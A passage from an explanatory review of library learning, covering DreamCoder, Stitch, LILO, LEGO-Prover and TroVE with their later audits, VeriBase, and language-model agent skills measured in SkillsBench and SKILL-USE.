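The library helps only if it shortens solutions. If the five new functions are useless for a task and the solution still takes 12 steps, the number of candidates rises to 25¹², about 15 times what it was before learning. This is the utility problem again, but with extra search branches instead of extra rules to check. If the solution does shrink to four steps, the library can grow to 8,000 functions before the search is as long as the original one. The neural network also offsets the extra search that a larger library creates. If it can narrow the 25 functions to five plausible ones at each step, only 5⁴ = 625 candidates remain for a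 four-step solution.

### What DreamCoder learned

One of DreamCoder's training tasks was to sort a list of numbers. It first learned `filter`, which keeps only the items that meet some condition. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest number in a list, then used that function to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by asking for the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. DreamCoder found this solution, which has five function calls, in less than 10 minutes of search. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

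The sorting program is short, but it goes through the list again for every n, so on long lists it is much slower than splitting and merging. This slowness doesn't affect the program's description length, which measures only how much code it contains.

To test DreamCoder on physics, Ellis and colleagues collected 60 laws and mathematical identities from students' revision sheets and gave it numerical data that fitted each one. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and a few functions for handling lists, and after eight cycles it had found 93% of the equations. Along the way it built functions for adding vectors, measuring their length and taking their inner product, and then a general pattern for inverse-square laws. It used this pattern for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force, so a reader has to check the pattern only once, as with `square`.

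Text editing shows more clearly how much learning helped. Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a programming competition, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of them, taking an average of 235 seconds each. Afterwards, it solved 79.6%, taking an average of 40 seconds each. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor, which had a separate hand-made library for each problem.

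This comparison holds the time limit fixed, but learning had changed both the library and the neural network, so Ellis and colleagues also removed each in turn. The complete system solved the most new problems in every kind of task. The difference was largest in drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, where DreamCoder solved nearly all of the new tasks and no alternative passed 60%. Some of the alternatives stored whole solutions without breaking them into parts, and they also did worse, so the benefit came from choosing reusable parts rather than simply remembering more.

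DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library was deeper, with more layers of functions calling other functions (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because the library and the success rate both tend to grow during training, and either could grow without causing the other to. The 10-minute limit leaves out the computation used for learning, typically about a day on 20 to 100 processors. In the most demanding experiment, DreamCoder started from a few primitives of the 1959 programming language Lisp and rebuilt much of the standard toolkit for processing lists. This took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, for 20 introductory programming exercises. That much computation is justified only if the system then uses the library to solve many more problems.

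### Can people read the result?

People can run and check a DreamCoder program without understanding the search that found it, just as they can with code from a language model. The neural network that guides the search is no easier to interpret than any other, but it only affects which programs DreamCoder tries.

Ellis and colleagues consider the libraries interpretable because they recognised many of the functions, including routines for drawing polygons and spirals. But DreamCoder identifies a function only by its code, so people must work out what the function does before they can give it a name such as `filter`. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *LILO* that deciphering a DreamCoder library takes knowledge of the subject and familiarity with lambda calculus, the notation its programs are written in.

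### Stitch: finding shared pieces faster

Refactoring was also slow. Bowers and colleagues built Stitch, which avoids most of the rewriting by constructing candidate functions directly, from the outside in. Each candidate starts with gaps, which Stitch fills one at a time. In the example above, it might build `3 + ?` before `3 + a × b`.

Filling a gap makes a candidate more specific, so the finished function can match only where the unfinished one already did. In the three programs, `3 + ?` matches four pieces of code, which contain 7, 7, 7 and 3 symbols. A function made by filling its gap can't save more symbols than it replaces, so it can save at most 24. If Stitch has already found a function that saves 30, it can discard `3 + ?` and every function that could be made from it. The limit never underestimates the possible saving, so Stitch doesn't lose the best function by discarding candidates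 this way.

On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used less than a hundredth of the memory, even though Bowers and colleagues gave DreamCoder eight processors and Stitch one. Stitch's libraries usually compressed the solutions at least as well. They then tested both systems on eight larger collections, each with 250 drawing or building programs. DreamCoder found no functions in any of them after hours of running with 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch's average time on each collection was about a minute or less, and its libraries shortened programs outside the set it learned from by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6.

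Those unseen programs were already written and came from the same collections as the ones Stitch had learned from. The test therefore shows that the functions generalise within each collection, but not that a problem solver would call them on new tasks. Some later libraries went largely unused.

Stitch gains speed by comparing programs as they are written, but this means it does not recognise 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 as two cases of doubling. It also cannot discover `map` from the programs that double and decrement, because the arithmetic would first have to be written as a separate function. Bowers and colleagues overcame much of this limitation by briefly refactoring the programs before running Stitch. The two steps together still took less than 2% of DreamCoder's computing time.

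### LILO: adding names and descriptions

Stitch labels its functions with numbers, such as `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues combined it with language models in a system called LILO. One language model writes programs for each task from its description, and a conventional search looks for solutions the model has missed. Stitch then extracts shared functions, and another language model uses each function's code and some examples of its use to write a name and a short description. When Stitch extracted an expression that matches a, e, i, o or u, for instance, the model named it `vowel_regex`, and later functions could define a consonant as anything that doesn't match `vowel_regex`.

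The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The version of DreamCoder in the table also used Stitch and the task descriptions.

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
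| Language model with search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO: language model, search and named library | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Giving the language model an unnamed library made it worse at all three kinds of task. Grand and colleagues suspect that rewriting the example programs with labels like `fn_42` obscured what the programs did, since language models rely on names to interpret code. Adding names and descriptions recovered 9.7 points in text editing and 2.3 in questions about scenes, but nothing in drawing. Even with these, the model did no better than it had without a library.

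The complete LILO system has the highest score in every column, but part of its advantage over the language model alone comes from the search. Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the library, and the gains there are 0.5, 0.3 and 11.2 points. The gain in drawing is uncertain because LILO's results varied widely, with an average of 49.0% and a best run of 73.9%. The programs came from Codex, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and newer models may handle unfamiliar functions better.

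Libraries made a much larger difference to a search program that had no language model. Grand and colleagues gave each final library to the same search program with the same time limit. The search solved 0.9% of drawing tasks with only the primitives, 30.6% with DreamCoder's library and 41.1% with LILO's. For text editing, the figures were 22.0%, 41.6% and 64.3%. This is good evidence that a library can help a program solve more tasks in the same computing time, not counting the time spent building the library.

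DreamCoder's search doesn't depend on function names, so it would have found the same programs if every function had been called `fn_42`. A language model relies on names much as a human programmer does, so making a library easier to read can also make a system that uses a language model more capable. But what helps a language model may not help people as much.

The evidence on human readers is thin. Grand and colleagues inspected selected functions themselves and thought the language models were remarkably good at working out what the code meant, but they did not measure whether other people understood it faster or predicted its results more accurately. They also found mistakes. Two functions that draw polygons had names that described moving and turning without mentioning polygons, and one was wrongly described as doubling a length at each step, when the length stays constant. The language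 model documents functions in sequence with its earlier output as context, so it sometimes repeated a statement that was true of one function when describing another. A misleading name may be worse for readers than a meaningless one like `fn_42`, because it gives them less reason to check the code.

### Which helpers people keep

People also build libraries as they work, and two papers from 2026 examined how they choose what to keep. In *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to reproduce 14 patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants had five basic shapes, such as a line and a diagonal, and seven operations, such as reflecting a pattern or adding two together. To make a thick cross, for example, someone could add a horizontal line to its reflection to form a thick bar, turn a copy of the bar on its side, and add the two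 bars together. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later puzzles.

Participants saved 470 helpers and got 92.4% of the patterns right. Helpers appeared in 21% of the steps on the first puzzle and 87% on the last. The puzzles also became harder, so the increase may reflect greater need as well as greater skill. A search program that began each puzzle from the basic shapes solved the first six within its limits, while one that stored its past solutions solved all 14. The experiment had no control group without helpers, so it can't show how much they improved human performance.

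The time people took to solve a puzzle had a correlation of 0.82, across the 14 patterns, with the number of candidates the library-building program had to examine. The length of the solution, measured in basic shapes, did not reliably predict solving time. A long solution can evidently be easy to find if most of it is already in the library, which is consistent with the search arithmetic.

DreamCoder and Stitch choose functions by how well they compress solutions that already exist. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people instead keep what they expect to need. In the first experiment, each pattern built on an earlier one, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. The data are probably the same as Zhao and colleagues', because the number of participants, their ages and their accuracy all match.

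The second experiment used 16 new patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group combined the same hidden component with other shapes in different ways. After the first pattern in a group, the component has normally appeared only once, and a program that compresses past patterns will tend to store the largest piece available, which is the finished pattern. This is of little use for the next three. A person who guesses that the component will recur can save it immediately.

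Hernandez Cano and colleagues scored each set of helpers by how much it would shorten the solutions to the whole sequence, including puzzles still to come. In the first experiment, people and a program modelled on DreamCoder's method both scored close to the best set of helpers that could have been chosen with hindsight. In the second, people again scored close to the best set, but the program scored lower. People also beat GPT-5.2 in both experiments, whether or not the model could see its previous puzzles, although the researchers ran it at a low reasoning setting.

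These results are evidence against the idea that people choose helpers only by how well they compress past tasks. It is less clear what people do instead, because Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a model that predicts future puzzles and chooses helpers accordingly. People might prefer simple, versatile shapes without predicting anything, and GPT-5.2 is only one stand-in for such a preference. The human score also came from the helpers that participants saved most often as a group. Pooling them removes individual mistakes, so a typical person's own library may have been worse than the score suggests.

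## LEGO-Prover and TroVE: are learned tools reused, and do they help people check answers?

DreamCoder adds a function to its library only if the function shortens solutions it has already found. Two later systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, dropped that test and relied on a language model to write reusable lemmas or functions. Both solved more mathematics problems than the methods their designers compared them with, and the designers credited the libraries. But other researchers later counted how often the systems reused what they had stored, and found that they almost never did.

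### How LEGO-Prover works

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) introduces a system that turns a proof written in English into one that Isabelle, a proof-checking program, will accept. Its two parts, a prover and an evolver, run side by side and share a store of lemmas. Both prompt ChatGPT.

The prover rewrites the English proof in smaller steps and lists lemmas that might help. It uses this list to look up similar lemmas in the store and saves it as requests for the evolver. ChatGPT then reads the retrieved lemmas and writes a complete Isabelle proof, which may include new lemmas. Isabelle checks the result. Lemmas that pass are added to the store, and the statements of those that fail are added to the requests.

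Lemmas written for one problem tend to fit only that problem, so the evolver tries to make them more general, for example by replacing a fixed number with a variable. It also tries to prove the requested lemmas. It stores a new lemma only if Isabelle accepts the proof and the lemma isn't a near-copy of an existing one.

The designers tested LEGO-Prover on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from school mathematics competitions, half for validation and half for testing. With 100 attempts per problem, it proved 57.0% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier method. By the end, the store held 22,532 lemmas. With 50 attempts per problem, removing the store and the evolver lowered the validation score from 50.4% to 47.1%, or about eight problems.

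They also found that retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of the 135 validation problems they inspected. In about half of these cases ChatGPT copied a lemma into the proof, and in the rest it imitated one. The prover did use its stored lemmas, but this doesn't show that it reused them across problems. One of the designers' examples is a lemma that x + 1/(2x) is at least √2 for any positive x. The problem it helped to solve is the same inequality with the terms rearranged, so LEGO-Prover probably wrote the lemma for that problem.

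### How TroVE works

Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TROVE*, describe a system that answers questions by writing short Python programs. It works through the questions in order and never sees the correct answers. For each question a language model writes 15 programs, five in each of three modes:

- In import mode, the prompt tells the model to use functions from the library.
- In create mode, it tells the model to write a new function that could help with later questions.
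- In skip mode, the model uses only Python's ordinary functions.

TroVE runs all 15 programs, discards any that crash, and takes the most common answer. If two answers tie, it chooses the program with the fewest operations. Any new function in the winning program joins the library. Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes the functions it has used fewer than ½ log₁₀ n times, where n is the number of questions so far. After 1,000 questions the threshold is 1.5, so it keeps only functions used at least twice.

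Wang and colleagues tested TroVE on 3,201 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using CodeLlama, a small open model with seven billion parameters. They reported that the model solved 20% of the problems with TroVE, compared with 12% when it wrote plain Python.

### Counting reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, audited both systems. For LEGO-Prover, they examined the published records of successful attempts. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, only 1,233 reached the prover in a successful attempt. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. Because a word-for-word search would miss a copy with a changed comment, they also searched for the lemmas' names alone. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in more.

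TroVE's records weren't public, so the auditors ran it again on MATH. It ended with 15 functions, all from three of the seven subjects. TroVE reused only two of them in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice). The count leaves out statements that load Python's standard libraries, because the model could easily have written those without TroVE.

Three reuses can't explain a rise from 12% to 20%, which is about 250 extra questions. The case against LEGO-Prover's library is less complete, because the count of reuses leaves out two ways a lemma might help. The model might adapt it as an example, or the evolver might draw on it when writing new lemmas.

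### Stopping the systems from sharing

To cover those possibilities, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran ablations that blocked reuse and left almost everything else in place. They gave each of LEGO-Prover's problems its own stores, so the evolver kept working but nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 randomly chosen problems, with 50 attempts each, this version solved one problem fewer than the full system in each of two trials. The lemmas that might have made the difference were elementary, such as the fact that a² is never negative. The researchers acknowledged that 12 problems give a library few chances to be useful, so this is weak evidence.

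The TroVE ablation was larger. The auditors switched off import mode, which uses the learned library, and divided the 15 attempts between the other two modes. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two. In number theory it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. Accuracy fell slightly in geometry, but the libraries TroVE had learned there contained no functions, only statements that load standard ones.

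The designers' own ablations removed more than the libraries. Removing LEGO-Prover's evolver, for instance, also removed its second attempt at failed lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think this self-correction accounts for much of LEGO-Prover's gain. For TroVE, they point to repeated sampling followed by a vote. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually win a vote among 15 attempts, even without a library.

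### Giving the simpler method the same computation

If that explanation of TroVE is correct, plain Python should do about as well when it also gets 15 attempts. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) tested this with the original model in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. Plain Python solved 24% of the problems and TroVE 22%. With a single attempt, plain Python solved 14%, close to the 12% first published, so the original comparison probably gave TroVE 15 attempts and plain Python only one.

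They also found a mistake in TroVE's program. It was meant to hold one vote among all 15 answers, but it actually chose a winner within each mode and then voted among the three winners. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and the attempts come out like this:

```
import:   8  8  8  7  7
create:   9  9  9  7  7
skip:     5  5  5  7  7
```

In a single vote, the answer 7 wins with six votes, but it loses within every mode and so never reaches the final round. Fixing the mistake raised TroVE's score to 25%, one percentage point above plain Python, but the difference is not significant.

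Choosing better among the answers would help far more than the library does. At least one of TroVE's 15 programs was right for 44% of the problems, compared with 43% for plain Python. Both methods therefore generate the correct answer to nearly a fifth of the problems but don't select it.

For LEGO-Prover, the imbalance was that each attempt cost more, because the evolver runs the whole time and the prover works in two stages. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, estimated that an attempt costs about six times as much as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that asks a model for the whole proof and keeps no library. With the reasoning model o3-mini, it costs 14 times as much. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

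| Model and share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

LEGO-Prover's lead with the two stronger models disappears once the costs are equal. Those results come from small samples. A tenth of the test set is about 24 problems, so a gap of four percentage points is one problem. On the full test set, Draft-Sketch-Prove solved twice as many problems at the same cost. Stopping LEGO-Prover early to equalise costs might be unfair if its library needs time to grow, so the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove extra attempts until it cost as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did as well or better with both GPT-4o models. The researchers couldn't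 afford the same test with o3-mini.

The follow-up also looked for "soft reuse", in which a model adapts a stored lemma instead of copying it. The researchers measured how much of a lemma's text appears in a solution in the same order. If a lemma has 20 words and 15 of them appear in order, the score is 75%. Proofs matched retrieved lemmas more closely than other lemmas from the same store, so the models evidently adapted the retrieved lemmas. But a retrieved lemma was no more likely than any other to match two different solutions. LEGO-Prover was breaking problems into parts, which can be useful in itself, but it seldom reused those parts in a second problem.

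### Libraries that did help with later problems

The benchmarks may be part of the problem. After reading the MATH problems, the auditors tentatively concluded that they are too varied for new Python functions to help, and that standard libraries already cover what the problems have in common. A system could therefore be capable of learning a library but have no use for one on these problems.

Software verification offers more occasions for reuse, because programs often sort lists, count items and search text. In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs along with proofs of their correctness in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. They built a library from 4,191 tasks and tested it on others, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The average success rate was 63.0% with no library and 73.0% with this one. It reached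 78.5% when they added a second library, built from tasks more like those in the test.

The models reused theorems from these libraries. In 173 of the 661 successful runs with both libraries, the model cited a stored theorem by its full name, and other runs may have used one less explicitly. For example, VeriBase took two theorems about the largest number in a list from a program that works out how full a waiting room gets. A model later used them to verify a program about overlapping intervals. The model finished in 213 seconds with the library, but had run out of time without one.

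VeriBase is much more selective than LEGO-Prover. It rewrites each solution in a more general form, keeps only material that resembles something in at least three tasks, and merges entries that overlap. On one set of 100 tasks, the model GLM 5.2 succeeded 69% of the time without a library and 85% with the finished libraries. Without the merging, VeriBase had the same utility problem as Soar. Its library was nearly three times as large, and the success rate fell to 65%, lower than with no library.

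The 30-minute limit excludes the work of building the library, which cost about $431 in model use for the general one. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) includes that work by comparing methods at equal total cost. Its system, EvoLib, builds its library while it solves the test problems. On a set of hard programming tasks, EvoLib did better with one library shared by all the problems than with a separate library for each, whereas the same ablation made almost no difference to LEGO-Prover. EvoLib solved 40.8% of these tasks, compared with 37.2% for repeated sampling, but it only tied with the best sampling method on a second programming benchmark. Language models can evidently gain from a shared library, but the gains over sampling at equal cost are modest so far.

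### Do tools help people check answers?

A library could help people check a system's work even if it doesn't help the system itself. Wang and colleagues, who designed TroVE, tested this by asking six people to judge whether programs written to answer 100 questions about Wikipedia tables were correct. Some programs used plain Python, some used tools that the model had written for that one question, and some came from TroVE.

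| Type of program | Correct judgements | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 77% | 25.5 |
| Single-use tools | 88% | 30.7 |
| TroVE | 87% | 17.5 |

Checking TroVE's programs took 31.4% less time than checking plain Python, while checking programs with single-use tools was 20.4% slower than checking plain Python. A likely explanation is that a reader who has checked a function once can recognise it the next time, whereas every single-use tool is new. TroVE's library for all 4,344 table questions had 11 entries, while the single-use method produced 537. Program length can't fully explain the result, because the programs with single-use tools were the shortest across the full set of table questions, averaging 8.4 operations against 9.2 for TroVE and 24.3 for plain Python. The experiment didn't directly test whether recognising functions saved time, for example by measuring whether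 people sped up each time a function came back.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The TroVE paper reports that people checked its programs 13% more accurately, a relative increase from 77% with plain Python to 87%. But only about a fifth of the programs were right across the full set of questions. If the 100 examples were typical, someone who rejected every program would have scored about 80%, better than the participants did with plain Python. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, the TroVE paper reports only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the tools helped people catch errors or made them more inclined to reject programs.

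Six people is also a very small sample. If the published standard deviations describe the spread among participants, TroVE's 8-second advantage over plain Python is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. The 5-second slowdown with single-use tools is 0.9 times its standard error and could easily be chance. One participant was faster with single-use tools than with plain Python.

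These results are consistent with the audit, which counted reuse in mathematics, while the participants read programs about tables. Table questions repeatedly need the same few operations, and TroVE learned functions for them, including one that finds a row meeting a condition and returns a value from the row below. The auditors did not count how often TroVE reused such functions. Some evidence suggests, though, that the library did little to help TroVE answer questions correctly, even on tables. In a single run by Sesterhenn and colleagues, plain Python with 15 attempts correctly answered 25% of questions from the same table dataset, compared with TroVE's published 21%, a figure that predates the correction to its voting. The tools may therefore have made programs for these questions quicker to check without making the system better at answering them.

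## Agent skills: written procedures that language models load

TroVE's library held Python functions. Many language-model agents now use libraries of written instructions instead, and developers call each set of instructions a skill. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands and reading files.

### From Minecraft to SKILL.md

The idea of agent skills grew out of code libraries. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft, sets itself increasingly difficult tasks. When Voyager judges that it has succeeded at a new task, it stores the solution as a program. It could then reuse a program for making a wooden pickaxe, for example, in a task that involves mining stone.

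Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, follows this line of work from Voyager to 2026 and finds that researchers now use the word "skill" for six different things, including programs, written lessons and changes to a model's weights. One of the six is the SKILL.md package, a format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and that agents from several companies can now read. It is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference files. A made-up example might look like this:

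```
name: lab-units
description: Put medical test results into standard units.
             Use when a table mixes several units.

1. Delete rows with missing values.
2. Compare each result with the normal range in ranges.csv.
3. If a result is far outside its range, try the
   conversions listed there.
4. Run check.py on the finished table.
```

An agent loads a skill in stages. At first, the model's input contains only the name and description of each skill in the library. If a skill seems useful, the agent opens its numbered instructions, and it reads `ranges.csv` or runs `check.py` only when it reaches the steps that use them. This saves space in the input. The median SKILL.md file is about 1,200 tokens long, so 100 files of that length would take up 120,000 tokens, while 100 descriptions of 50 tokens each take up 5,000.

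A skill's name and description work like the interface of `square`, but the agent has to read the body and itself carry out any steps that aren't in scripts. It may skip some steps or do them differently.

### Skills from people and skills from models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much skills help on 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk and analysing investment funds' filings. It tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and shows it the available skills. Each pairing attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected and checked. A fixed test program decided whether each attempt passed.

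With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every set-up improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points, even though the agents took about as long as before. On the flood task, agents without skills improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. Agents with skills, one of which named the standard method and the functions that compute it, passed 68.5% of the time.

These tasks favour skills, though, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also chose skills from the top quarter by quality, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

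On three set-ups they also tested skills that the models wrote for themselves. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Set-up | No skills | Self-written | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. Jiang and colleagues quote an earlier version of the benchmark, in which curated skills raised scores by an average of 16.2 points and self-written skills lowered them by only 1.3. The size of the loss from self-written skills is therefore unsettled.

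It is also unclear why self-written skills lowered the scores. One agent wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with them. Nobody had tested these skills, whereas DreamCoder stores only parts of solutions that have worked. But Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them found no sign that the second agent had looked at the skills, so bad advice may explain little of the drop in those two set-ups. In Claude Code both agents shared a single run, and in at least one case writing the skill used up the run before the second agent had produced anything.

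Tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained almost nothing. The utility problem from Soar seems to apply here too, since the model must process each extra page, which may not be relevant.

### Can skills make up for size?

Li and colleagues report that smaller models with skills can match larger models without them. In their example, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of attempts with skills, while the stronger models GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M3 passed 32.7% and 29.7% without them. With skills, those two passed 58.4% and 53.0%.

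Comparing larger and smaller models from the same company isolates the effect of size better, although the versions differ too. In the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skills (47.2%) narrowly beat the larger Claude Opus 4.8 without them (45.7%). But GPT-5.4 Mini with skills (41.4%) scored well below GPT-5.5 without them (51.5%), and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with skills (20.1%) scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro without them (33.8%).

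*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with published sizes on the same 87 tasks. With skills, Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters) passed at most 24.5% of the tasks in any of three harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) passed at least 34.1% without skills. Skills also widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and Qwen, in one harness from 10.7 to 19.2 percentage points. A model evidently needs some ability before it can use written procedures, so skills can make up for a modest difference in size but probably not a large one.

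Cheng and colleagues also tested organisation more directly, by keeping the skills the same and changing only their presentation. For 41 tasks with at least three skills each, they gave agents the skills as a plain list, in a recommended order, in stages with a goal for each, or as a chart of which files each step should produce and which later steps need them. Compared with the plain list, the chart raised pass rates by 6.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Qwen and by 11.4 for DeepSeek. The recommended order raised DeepSeek's pass rate by 8.1 points, but the other two models' by less than one.

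In a task about reading receipts, the chart told agents to save the recognised text, then the extracted dates and totals, before building a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the chart and failed all three under each of the other arrangements. In one of the passing runs, it went back to the saved text, extracted the fields again and rebuilt the spreadsheet. The saved files worked like Hora's subassemblies, because a mistake in a later step did not destroy the earlier work. They would also give a person something to check between the photograph and the final total, though nobody measured this.

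The comparison involves more than arrangement, because the researchers wrote each chart by hand after reading the task, so each chart also contained some of the planning that the agent would otherwise have had to do.

### Choosing from 34,000 skills

In SkillsBench, each agent has a handful of skills that suit its task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some of these skills nearly give away the solution. For example, the three skills for the flood task together give the download source for water levels, the address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues screened the benchmark's skills for leaked answers, so the disagreement is about how specific a general procedure may be.

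Liu and colleagues made the conditions more realistic in steps, using 84 of the tasks and a pool of 34,198 public skills. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent told to load all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, agent chooses | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches pool that includes curated skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
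| Agent searches pool without curated skills | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain from using skills shrank from 20 points to 3, and the other two models did slightly worse than they did without skills. This was partly because agents didn't always load the skills they had. Even when only the curated skills were available, Claude loaded all of them in just 49% of runs. When Claude had to search the pool, the best search method found about two thirds of the curated skills in its top five results.

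Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting each agent attempt the task once, judge which of its retrieved skills had helped, and combine the useful parts into new skills. With the curated skills in the pool, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks were not designed with skills in mind, Claude passed 57.7% with no skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with rewritten ones. However, the rewriting includes a practice attempt, so some of the last gain may come from extra computation, as most of TroVE's gain did.

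### Skills that agents improve by trial and error

Agents that write poor skills at first may write better ones after seeing the results. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent runs a skill on training tasks, looks for the cause of each failure and writes one or two revised versions. It tests the revisions and asks a separate agent to review them. It can create up to four revisions of each skill. The agent's instructions for this process are also a skill, which it had earlier revised by the same method.

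On 83 SkillsBench tasks, agents passed 45.5% with no skill, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with the optimised ones. With skills that agents wrote without testing, they passed 42.9%, slightly less than with no skill, as in the earlier version of SkillsBench. The optimised skills also beat the curated ones when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the harness.

The optimised skills' lead over skills curated by people varies by field. Curated skills scored 10 to 17 points higher in cybersecurity, science and finance. In mathematics, the optimised skills scored 92% against 40% for the curated ones, but that category has only five tasks. Without those five, the overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about 1.2.

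The optimising agent could also read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks, while the people who wrote the curated skills were not supposed to build that material into them. It tuned a separate skill for each task, so this experiment shows that practice can improve a written procedure, but not that the procedure helps with other problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for reuse across problems in mathematical libraries and found hardly any. Each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens to optimise, most of them repeated text that the system could process with little computation. As with DreamCoder, that work is worthwhile only if agents use the result many times.

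### What a skill file reveals about an agent

Anyone who can read English can read most skill files, which is a clear advantage over a DreamCoder library. But a skill file describes what its writer wanted the agent to do, so it helps a reader predict the agent's behaviour only if the agent opens and follows it.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measured these things separately. They paired 79 published skills with 177 tasks and examined each agent's record of commands and the files it produced. The first measure is whether the agent opened the skill. The second, compliance, is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that it carried out, and the third is the share of the skill's prohibitions that it respected. The overall score for a run is

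0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × prohibitions respected

if the agent opened the skill, and 0 if it didn't. An agent that opens a skill, completes 60% of the required steps and respects 70% of the prohibitions scores 0.63.

The best of 16 set-ups, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.613. It opened the right skill 97% of the time, so its main weakness was following the instructions. Even when agents had opened the skill, no set-up averaged above 0.638 for compliance. Other models did badly because they seldom opened the skill. GLM-5.1 in Claude Code matched that top compliance figure but opened the skill in only 32% of runs. Giving agents the full text from the start led them to use skills more often but hardly changed how well they followed them.

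Han and colleagues deliberately left out any step that a strong model would take without being told, so their figures cover the steps for which a reader most needs the file. A reader who expected the agent to follow all of these steps would be wrong about more than a third of them. The file is still informative, because the published averages for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code imply that runs that never opened the skill met roughly a third of its requirements, compared with 59% for runs that did.

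A forecast would also have to account for the harness. With the same files, GPT-5.5's compliance after opening a skill was 0.625 in Claude Code and 0.490 in Codex. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't call for its procedure, the models that followed skills best tended to be the ones that opened them unnecessarily.

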